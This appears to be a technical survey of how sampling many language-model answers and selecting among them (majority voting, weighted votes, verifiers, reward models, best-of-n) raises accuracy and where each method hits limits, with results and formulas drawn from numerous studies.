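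They also used an existing set of answers from a much weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely improved after that, while coverage rose to 88%. Voting therefore added 18 points to the accuracy of a single attempt but left a selection gap of 43 points.

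The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Therefore, in more than half of the problems solved by voting, the right answer received less than half of the votes and won because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

Majority voting levels off at a higher accuracy with more recent models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) measured this plateau for several reasoning models. On the 2025 AIME, Nemotron3-30B rose from 90.2% with one attempt to 96.7% with voting. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a harder set of science problems, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 33.8% to 50.0%.

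### When more votes lower accuracy

A benchmark usually contains some problems on which the model's most common answer is right and others on which it is wrong. Extra votes raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second, so average accuracy can rise and then fall. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) derived this result for questions with two possible answers.

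For example, suppose a model is right 85% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of a test, and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 67% with one sample per question and 71% with a majority vote over five. With more samples, accuracy declines towards 60%, because voting eventually gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Accuracy rises first because the model's success rate on easy questions is further from one half, so voting settles on an answer to them with fewer samples. If the model were right 65% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, voting would settle sooner on the hard ones, and accuracy could fall before it rose.

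Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in real data, when GPT-3.5 checked 500 factual claims using between 2 and 1,000 samples per claim. On one hard claim, the model chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared one sample with a vote over 64 samples on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, and the chance fell on 65.7% of the questions.

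These results are compatible because the losses are limited. Voting can lower accuracy by at most ten points on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by 60 points on one that the model gets right 40% of the time if the errors are scattered. Someone who cares only about average accuracy would still vote. Voting only on the questions where it helps would be better, but Bahuguna found no way to identify them with little extra compute. Strong agreement among the samples was a poor guide, since the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most.

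Both of those models are small and answer without long reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, which use the same weights in either mode. With reasoning on, wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%.

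This should make voting less effective, but reasoning also made the models more accurate. Across five benchmarks, the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, leaving far fewer problems where a wrong answer could win the vote. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of single-attempt errors, both for models with reasoning and for models without it.

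### What the effective number of samples measures

Bay and Yearick also describe another limit, which concerns how precisely sampling measures a model's accuracy. They borrow a formula from survey statistics. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them is less informative than interviewing ten strangers. In the same way, n samples for one problem are worth fewer than n attempts at different problems:

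effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation, across the benchmark, between the correctness of two samples for the same problem. If the samples for each problem are independent, ρ comes entirely from differences in difficulty between problems and equals the variance of p, the single-attempt success rate, divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. If all problems are equally hard, ρ is 0 and every sample counts as an independent one. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, ρ is 1 and repeating an attempt adds no information.

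As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. In the data of Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so the limit was between 1.6 and 2.5. Ten thousand attempts at each of their 128 problems therefore measured accuracy on problems of that kind about as precisely as one attempt at each of 200 to 320 different problems would have. To make a benchmark score more precise, it is better to add problems than attempts.

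But the formula doesn't give the chance that at least one sample is right. In the earlier example, where half the benchmark's problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, ρ is about 0.33. Going from ten samples per problem to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 2.5 to 3.0, but raises coverage from 50% to 82%. The additional samples hardly change the estimate of average accuracy, but they include right answers to many of the hard problems.

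The formula doesn't determine the voting ceiling either. The problem whose errors are scattered and the problem with one popular error both have p = 0.30, so they contribute equally to ρ, but voting solves only the first.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, nevertheless use the same formula to decide when to stop adding votes. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, they calculate that 32 samples are worth 1.67. This works in their experiments partly because they count a vote as correct only when more than half of the samples are right. Whether that happens depends only on p, so the spread of p is enough to predict the result. Ordinary majority voting does at least as well, since a right answer can also win with less than half of the votes.

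### Giving some votes more weight

A weighted vote adds up the weights of the candidates that give each answer, instead of counting every candidate equally. With many samples, it settles on the answer whose probability multiplied by the average weight of its candidates is largest. On the problem with the popular error, the right answer has probability 0.30 and its rival 0.40, so the right answer wins only if the average weight of its candidates is more than 0.40/0.30, or about 1.33, times that of its rival's. Weighting raises the ceiling if it reverses the result on enough problems of this kind. It can also lower the ceiling by giving more weight to a wrong answer that would otherwise have lost.

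One common weight is the model's confidence, which researchers usually calculate from the probabilities of the tokens it generated. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) combines weighting with a filter that keeps only the candidates with the highest confidence, such as the top 10% or 90%. According to the paper, keeping very few candidates is risky if the model is biased towards a wrong answer.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the model is more confident in right candidates than in wrong ones for the same problem. Greater confidence on easy problems is not enough, because it raises the weight of all candidates for a problem together. In Bahuguna's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, very high confidence was 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than wrong ones when all questions were pooled. Within individual questions, the difference was −1.4 points and statistically indistinguishable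 from zero.

Weighting votes by confidence therefore helps only a little. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With 16 samples, plain voting scored 78.59% and weighted voting 79.05%, while coverage was 87.19%. Choosing the most confident answer did worse than either vote, at 77.75%.

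Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time. The experiment used only eight samples per problem, so it doesn't rule out benefits with hundreds. The meaning of a confidence signal could also reverse. A high probability for the final answer suggested that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right when it answered without reasoning, but wrong when it answered with reasoning.

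Iwase and colleagues instead test whether an answer is reproducible. They cut off each candidate's reasoning after 75% of its tokens, have the model write the rest again, and give more weight to an answer that comes up both times. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark they tested, right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones.

They also proved when this raises the ceiling, for a problem with one right and one wrong answer. If a right answer reappears with probability r and a wrong one with probability w, the weighted vote settles on the right answer when:

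p > w / (r + w)

A plain vote requires p to be above 50%. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, r was 66.0% and w was 22.3%, which lowers the threshold to about 25%. For Nemotron2-9B on the same problems, r was 45.0% and w was 37.5%, which lowers it only to 45%.

These rates are averages over many problems, but the theorem depends on the rates for each particular problem. Right answers reappeared less often on problems that the model usually got wrong, which is where a plain vote most needs improvement. A popular error may also reappear more often than a typical wrong answer, because the model is more likely to give it in the first place.

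The measured benefit is mostly a saving in tokens. Across the 20 combinations, the method came within 1% of the improvement available from plain voting using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those spent on rewriting. There is also some evidence of a higher maximum accuracy. For Ministral3-14B on the 2025 AIME, plain voting levelled off at 57.6%, while a weighted vote in the same comparison reached 61.6%. Where plain voting already did very well, as with Nemotron3-30B on that exam, reweighting by reproducibility needed more tokens than plain voting to reach the same accuracy.

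### Would more varied samples raise the ceiling?

Bay and Yearick predict that settings that produce more varied answers will have higher voting plateaus. Their proposed test would use at least 200 problems and draw at least 256 samples per problem under each of several settings, varying the temperature, the range of tokens allowed at each step and the wording of the prompt. If the plateau stays the same across settings, increasing variety is not the way to raise it.

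Their proof of the ceiling doesn't imply this prediction. The ceiling depends on which answer is most common, and answers can become more varied without changing that. If the probability of the leading wrong answer fell from 0.40 to 0.30 and that of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.25, the samples would be more varied, but the vote would still settle on the wrong answer, though it would need more samples to do so. Variety helps only if it takes more probability from the leading wrong answer than from the right one.

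No result of the proposed test appears to have been published by early December 2026. In the closest experiment, Yu and colleagues compared eight samples from one prompt with one sample from each of eight differently structured prompts, using five models and 12 benchmarks. The varied prompts reduced the correlation between samples in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark combinations, by an average of 16%. Yet voting accuracy changed by less than two points on average in each subject area, rising in some and falling in others.

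This is weak evidence against the prediction. Eight samples may be too few to reach the plateau. Yu and colleagues also required more than half of the samples to be right, so their measure would miss any problem where varied prompts split the votes for a common wrong answer among several wrong answers and let the right answer win with, say, 30% of the votes.

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found mixed results in a smaller comparison that varied only the temperature. With the temperature raised from 0.6 to 1.0 and ten samples per problem, voting accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.3% on GSM8K but fell from 40.1% to 39.5% on MATH.

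## What happens when the check on answers is sometimes wrong?

A verifier can pick out a correct answer that would lose a majority vote, but most verifiers make mistakes. Test suites miss bugs, and models that judge answers accept some plausible wrong ones. When correct answers are rare, even a fairly accurate verifier accepts more wrong answers than correct ones.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

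Suppose a verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If the model's single-attempt success rate is p, a candidate is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to a verifier that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect candidates, so t = 0.95 and f = 0.05.

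| p | Correct candidates accepted, per 100,000 | Wrong candidates accepted, per 100,000 | Chance that an accepted one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 3,500 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

Accepting a candidate multiplies its odds of being correct by t/f, which is 19 here. At p = 0.01, the odds rise only from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99. For an accepted answer to that problem to be 89% likely to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in every 850 wrong candidates. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training data built from accepted solutions, derives the same formula for a verifier that accepts every correct solution.

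The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. If the verifier's errors are independent, more sampling brings in correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact accuracy for a program that draws N candidates and returns a random one of those accepted, or fails if there are none. With s = pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that any one candidate is accepted, it is:

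accuracy = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

For the problem with p = 0.01, this gives:

| Samples | At least one correct candidate | Correct answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 16% |

With few samples, the verifier usually accepts nothing, so its errors do little harm. With many samples, it almost always accepts at least one answer, and accuracy settles at the 16% from the first table. A proof checker avoids this ceiling because its f is zero.

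The formula also implies that a program may as well stop at the first answer the check accepts, since later accepted answers are no more reliable. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5% to 25% less computation and gave about the same accuracy.

### When the errors are not independent

The 16% ceiling depends on every wrong candidate having the same 5% chance of acceptance. Suppose the verifier accepts every wrong candidate on one problem in 20 and rejects every wrong candidate on the other 19. The average f is still 5%, and if p is 0.01 on every problem, an accepted candidate drawn from across all the problems is still correct only 16% of the time. But with enough samples, the program answers about 95% of the problems correctly, because the verifier accepts only correct candidates on 19 of every 20.

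An average error rate is therefore not enough to predict the ceiling. Iyengar proves that accuracy levels off quickly if f stays above some minimum on every problem. If f is close to zero on many problems, accuracy can keep rising slowly over a long range of N.

A verifier can also repeat its errors when it checks the same candidate again. If the errors of two checks were independent, requiring both to accept would multiply the odds by 19 twice and raise the 16% to 78%. But a stable test suite gives the same verdict every time, and different model judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500 problems. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six judges.

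A majority vote among judges makes their most common verdict on an answer even more likely. On MATH-500, replacing one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the acceptance rate of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra verdicts lower the accuracy ceiling on a problem exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. That happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, and overall accuracy barely changed. The judges' errors overlapped less on the science questions of GPQA, where using nine verdicts cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 percentage points.

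### Weak models and incomplete tests

A cheap model that keeps writing programs until one passes the tests might match an expensive model that writes only one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, the 164 problems introduced with Codex, and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Both come with short test suites, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

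Some programs passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, which limits how much resampling can help. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct and a strong model gets 85% right at the first attempt, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy however many programs it writes. Some of the models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

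Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs became less reliable as the number of attempts grew. Their explanation is that the easy problems are solved early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. They illustrate it with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, in which 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the program stops at the first acceptance, these figures imply:

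| Attempt | Problems on which it yields an accepted, correct program | Problems on which it yields an accepted, wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

From the third attempt on, sampling adds more wrong programs than correct ones. Accuracy still rises, so a user should keep sampling if wrong programs do no harm, but should stop after two attempts if a hidden bug does as much harm as a working program does good.

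The researchers measured this trade-off on the real samples for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, it was best not to try at all. At lower penalties the best number varied a lot, and it was much higher for the Code Llama models, which the researchers couldn't explain.

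Poor tests on some problems caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The limit therefore depends on the test suite as well as the model, and better tests would raise it.

Iyengar reanalysed the same samples in 2026 and presented the result as a replication, but the two studies use "false positive rate" for different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On HumanEval with the original tests, f rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, which looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found.

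A strong model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests than a weak model's, even though its accepted programs are more likely to be correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. Suppose also that the strong model's programs are correct with probability p = 0.9 and its wrong programs pass with probability f = 0.31, perhaps because its mistakes are subtler, while the weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015. Then 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

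Because f depends on the model being checked, an error rate measured on one model may not hold for another. Iyengar found that adjusting a reward model's threshold can remove the difference, but a test suite has no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the 8-billion-parameter version. After the thresholds were reset so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine did.

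### Tests that reject correct programs

Verifiers also reject correct candidates, which lowers t. If f is zero and t is not, this only makes sampling slower. If f is above zero, it also makes accepted answers less reliable, since halving t halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct. In the first example, with p = 0.3, halving t would lower the probability that an accepted answer is correct from 89% to 80%.

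Brown and colleagues found faulty checks in two of the benchmarks they used to measure coverage. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, repeated runs of the test suite on the same code gave different results. Some suites occasionally rejected the benchmark's own reference solution. In two cases the code handled Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that didn't sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others.

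Unstable tests are a particular problem for repeated sampling, because every candidate gets a new chance to pass by luck. If a faulty patch passes 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 such patches passes. Brown and colleagues recalculated their results without the problems that had unstable tests and found a similar coverage curve, so lucky passes don't explain why coverage rises with more samples.

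"Large Language Monkeys" ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 problems with such solutions in Python 3, 35 had at least one solution that failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out, such as a zero where the description promises a positive number, because a program generated them by altering existing inputs. A correct answer to one of these problems can fail unless it happens to produce the expected output, so measured coverage can be too low at a given number of samples.

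False rejections matter most when there are few other candidates. Iyengar studied software agents fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using a model that scored each patch for correctness. With one attempt per bug, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

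### Why best-of-n can get worse

Best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest score, so it is especially sensitive to scores that are much too high. Suppose a reward model scores candidates out of ten. On one problem, 30% of candidates are correct and score 8, 69% are wrong and score 5, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 9. Best-of-n succeeds only if the sample contains at least one correct candidate and none of the wrong candidates that score 9.

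| Samples | At least one correct candidate | Highest score is correct | Random choice among scores of 8 or more is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% | 97% |

The reward model's average accuracy is the same in every row, but a larger sample is more likely to include a candidate that the model overrates. A single overrated candidate is enough to get the highest score and be selected. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Accepting every candidate above a threshold avoids the problem here, because overrated candidates stay rare among those accepted.

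Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores, so it doesn't always decline. If the top scores are more reliable than the rest, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is more accurate than accepting any candidate that scores above a threshold.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large the damage can be. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers. For a problem where answers are simply right or wrong, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of always being right is:

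1/(pN) + ε√N

It applies once N is somewhat larger than 1/p. The first term falls as N grows because a correct answer is more likely to appear. The second term grows because the highest of N scores can come from a group of answers that makes up only about 1/N of the model's output. An error of size e confined to such a group adds e²/N to the average squared error, so e can be as large as ε√N. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model can be completely wrong about 1% of answers, and 100 samples will usually include one of them.

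Huang and colleagues also constructed problems on which the loss does grow this way. These are worst cases, but a user generally can't tell in advance at what N the results on a particular problem will start to get worse.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, selects a candidate at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always returning the one with the highest score. It computes a cutoff from all the scores and a caution setting. It then considers the candidates one at a time, returning each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and otherwise moving to the next. In the example above, with a cutoff of 5, it returns a candidate scoring 8 with probability 3/5 and one scoring 9 with probability 4/5. The overrated candidates have a small advantage, but they are so rare that about 96% of the returned answers are correct, however many samples there are.

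If the caution setting is too low, the cutoff rises above 8 and the program returns only overrated candidates. The best setting in theory depends on ε and on how rare good answers are, and both are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed setting, performance never falls below a certain level as N grows, though it can still decline towards that level.

They tested the method with four reward models of increasing size. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 samples:

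| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The remedy prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the remedy, because the researchers chose its best caution setting for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which often does better with fewer samples. They acknowledge that many of the differences across their experiments weren't statistically significant. Their theory predicts small differences on tasks with right or wrong answers, where best-of-n with a well-chosen n should be close to optimal.

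### Limiting how hard the program selects

Two theories presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, examine what happens when selection favours answers that the model rarely gives. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) caps how many times more often, on average, the program returns an answer than the model would generate it. The paper calls this "coverage", but it is a different measure from pass@k. If p is 0.01, a program that returns only correct answers needs a cap of at least 100.

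They compare a program that has an imperfect verifier with an ideal one that has a perfect verifier and the same cap. For p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, their formulas give:

| Cap | Accuracy with a perfect verifier | Accuracy with the imperfect one | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 21% | 9% | 12 |
| 17 | 41% | 16% | 25 |
| 50 | 71% | 16% | 55 |
| 100 or more | 100% | 16% | 84 |

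Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the transport regime, up to a cap of about 17, both programs improve as the cap rises, but the ideal one improves faster. In the policy improvement regime, between 17 and 100, only the ideal program keeps improving. In the saturation regime, beyond 100, neither changes. The imperfect verifier's final accuracy is pt/(pt + (1 − p)f), as before.

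The name "policy improvement" fits a stricter verifier better. The verifier in the table accepts 5.9% of candidates although only 1% are correct, so the gap between the ideal and imperfect programs widens in the middle regime. If a verifier is better than chance and accepts fewer candidates than are correct, the ideal program reaches 100% first, and the gap then narrows because the imperfect program keeps improving for a while.

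The theory assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the verifier only accepts or rejects. It also assumes that the share of the model's candidates the verifier accepts is known, which it usually isn't. Experiments with Qwen3 models matched the predicted curves, but their verifier accepted fewer candidates than were correct, so they tested the case in which the gap narrows.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) filters out rare answers to limit the errors caused by scoring some answers too highly. The method groups the samples by final answer, drops every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. It can also return several answers when a task allows more than one submission.

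The threshold drops rare answers because the reward model can be badly wrong about them without raising its average error much, which is also the reason for the ε√N term. If the average squared error is ε² and ε = 0.1, the error on an answer with a 25% chance of being sampled can be at most 0.2, but on an answer with a 1% chance it can be 1, the whole scale. The remaining answers are common enough that this limit is reasonably low, so drawing more samples no longer brings in worse errors.

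Di and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They assume that the average squared error is bounded, that each problem has exactly one best answer, and that the reward model scores this answer nearly correctly. They also set the threshold at three quarters of the model's probability of giving the best answer, a probability the user doesn't know. If the threshold is too high, the method discards the correct answer. If a wrong answer is both common and overrated, the average error is large and the guarantee is weak.

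In experiments with Best-of-Majority, Qwen3-4B answered AIME competition problems between 100 and 2,000 times each, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. Best-of-n tended to get worse with more samples, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and was ahead from 200 samples on. The threshold for those larger samples was 0.5%, so at 2,000 samples the method ignored any answer that appeared fewer than about ten times. These rare answers are often the ones that raise coverage at large sample sizes. The method therefore helps keep accuracy from falling as samples are added, but it can't use a correct answer that appears only once or twice.

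## Which ways of choosing come closest to full coverage?

Majority voting costs almost nothing once the samples exist, so a verifier is worth using only if it does better. Its accuracy alone doesn't show how much better it could have done, because coverage sets the limit. A more informative measure is the share it closes of the gap between voting and coverage:

gap closed = (accuracy − voting accuracy) / (coverage − voting accuracy)

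A method that matches voting closes 0% of the gap, and one that returns a correct candidate whenever there is one closes 100%. A method that does worse than voting gets a negative figure.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, call this the realization ratio. They sampled 16 answers per geometry problem from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained another copy of the model to estimate whether an answer was correct, and used the estimates to weight the votes. On 184 problems, plain voting scored 42.93%, the weighted vote scored 53.44%, and coverage was 79.35%. The share of the gap closed was:

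(53.44 − 42.93) / (79.35 − 42.93) = 10.51 / 36.42 = 29%

On a harder set of 441 problems it was only 12.5%. Doubling the samples from 8 to 16 on that set raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote stayed at about 38%.

Most of the losses came from problems where the correct answer appeared only once or twice among the 16. When it appeared once, the weighted vote returned it 5% of the time and best-of-n 15%. When it appeared three or more times, the weighted vote returned it 76% of the time and best-of-n 68%. Adding up scores helps when the correct answer is common but makes a rare one even harder to select.

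The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If coverage is only three points above voting, a one-point change due to chance is a third of the gap. The measure also depends on the baseline. Some researchers use a random choice or a single attempt instead of voting, which makes the same method look better if voting beats that baseline.

### Scoring whole answers or single steps

A reward model gives a finished answer a numerical score without generating any text, so it uses little compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones to the same problem. They then used it to choose among 32 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model about 20 times its size.

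On AIME 2025, best-of-n scored 60.8%, worse than plain voting at 66.6%. A vote weighted by the scores reached 68.8%. The best result, 69.1%, came from a rule called pessimistic verification, which takes the average score of an answer's candidates and subtracts a penalty for rarity:

average score − α · ln(N) / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of candidates, n is the number that gave this answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 32 candidates and α at 0.5, the value Montgomery and colleagues chose, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rare answer can beat the common one only if its score is at least 0.71 higher. Like the threshold in Best-of-Majority, the penalty helps prevent overrated rare answers from winning, but it can also make a correct rare answer lose.

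Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. The program combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest, so one bad step can give a low score to a solution that reached the right answer by luck. But scoring 64 solutions of 20 steps each takes 1,280 judgements, and the more accurate step-level models write out a long check for each step.

*GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) reduces the amount of checking by selecting which steps to check and using each result to help assess related steps. On three mathematics benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of checking every step. It needed 4.6 times fewer checks than competing methods that also choose what to check next.

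### Writing out a check before judging

A language model can also work through a candidate answer in writing before judging it. This lets it explicitly redo a calculation or test a claim, which a model that only outputs a score can't do.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) tested this kind of judging in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. They released 1,403,520 answers, 80 from each model configuration on each question it attempted. The questions are 306 competition mathematics problems and 3,600 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Other researchers can try new selection rules on these answers without paying to generate them.

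For 186 of the mathematics problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B critiqued each answer's understanding of the problem, its reasoning and the support for its conclusion. It then graded each of these on a 20-point scale, and the program returned the answer with the highest average grade. Qwen3.6 judged its own answers and those of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that can reason with low, medium or high effort. The last column follows from the published figures:

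| Model that wrote the 80 answers | One answer | Voting | Highest grade | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 94.6% | −50% |
| gpt-oss, low effort | 32.9% | 45.7% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 46% |
| gpt-oss, medium effort | 62.8% | 80.1% | 75.8% | 91.9% | −36% |
| gpt-oss, high effort | 73.0% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 93.5% | −47% |

Judging beat voting in only one case, where Qwen3.6 chose among answers from gpt-oss, a much weaker model at mathematics. Qwen3.6 got 83% of these problems right with a single answer of its own, so a user would have done better to have it solve the problems itself. Judging lost to voting in three cases, by five to eight problems each, so the exact size of these losses means little.

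The grades did carry information. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the whole collection, the correct one has the higher grade 87% of the time. But most such pairs come from different problems, and higher grades on easy problems don't help choose among answers to the same problem.

A model judge can make mistakes even when it has the answer key. On 120 older problems, another model in the study compared each answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with the correct one. Choosing answers by its verdicts gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for voting and coverage of 91.7%. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token gave 65.8%, ten points worse than a single attempt.

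*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested selection on questions about videos, also found that a verifier can reduce accuracy when voting already works well. On a benchmark where voting reached 91%, selection by a verifier scored 3.3 points lower. But the size of the gap between voting and coverage didn't predict how much selection helped.

A written check can also test the reasoning when the goal is to choose the correct answer. For each of 195 geometry problems, Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check one solution with the correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. It rejected the reasoning in 181 of the solutions with correct answers and in all 195 of the others. The solution with the correct answer got a better verdict in 16 pairs, a worse one in two and the same one in 177. Some rejections may have been too strict, because about 12% concerned details of the figure that the written problem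 didn't specify. But if a model often reaches correct answers by faulty reasoning, a strict check of the reasoning can't help much in picking out the correct answers.

### Paying for checks or for more samples

Time spent on checking could instead go into generating more candidates. Montgomery and colleagues measured both on a single Nvidia H100 chip, using AIME 2025 problems:

| Task, for 32 candidates | Average time per problem |
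|---|---|
| Generating the candidates | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each with the small reward model | 1.7 seconds |
| Checking each twice in writing | 3,424 seconds |

In just under 14 minutes, the chip could either generate 16 candidates and score them, or generate only one or two and check them in writing. With that much time, combining scores with voting was 15.3 points more accurate than written checks. The lead fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, when there was time to check four candidates. Written checks could be more accurate only above about 22.5 minutes.

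These times depend on the hardware, but counting arithmetic operations gives a similar result. Scoring 32 candidates added 2% to the operations needed to generate them, while checking each candidate once in writing added more than 150%. Written checks become worthwhile when further samples add little coverage, because only a better choice can then raise accuracy. The experiment used one model to generate answers and one to check them, so that point could be different for current models.

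### Comparing candidates with one another

A judge that grades candidates separately may give them almost the same grade. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined a model's scores for five attempts at each of 36 command-line tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and for 14 tasks it was below 0.02. Small random changes in the scores could therefore change which attempt the program returned.

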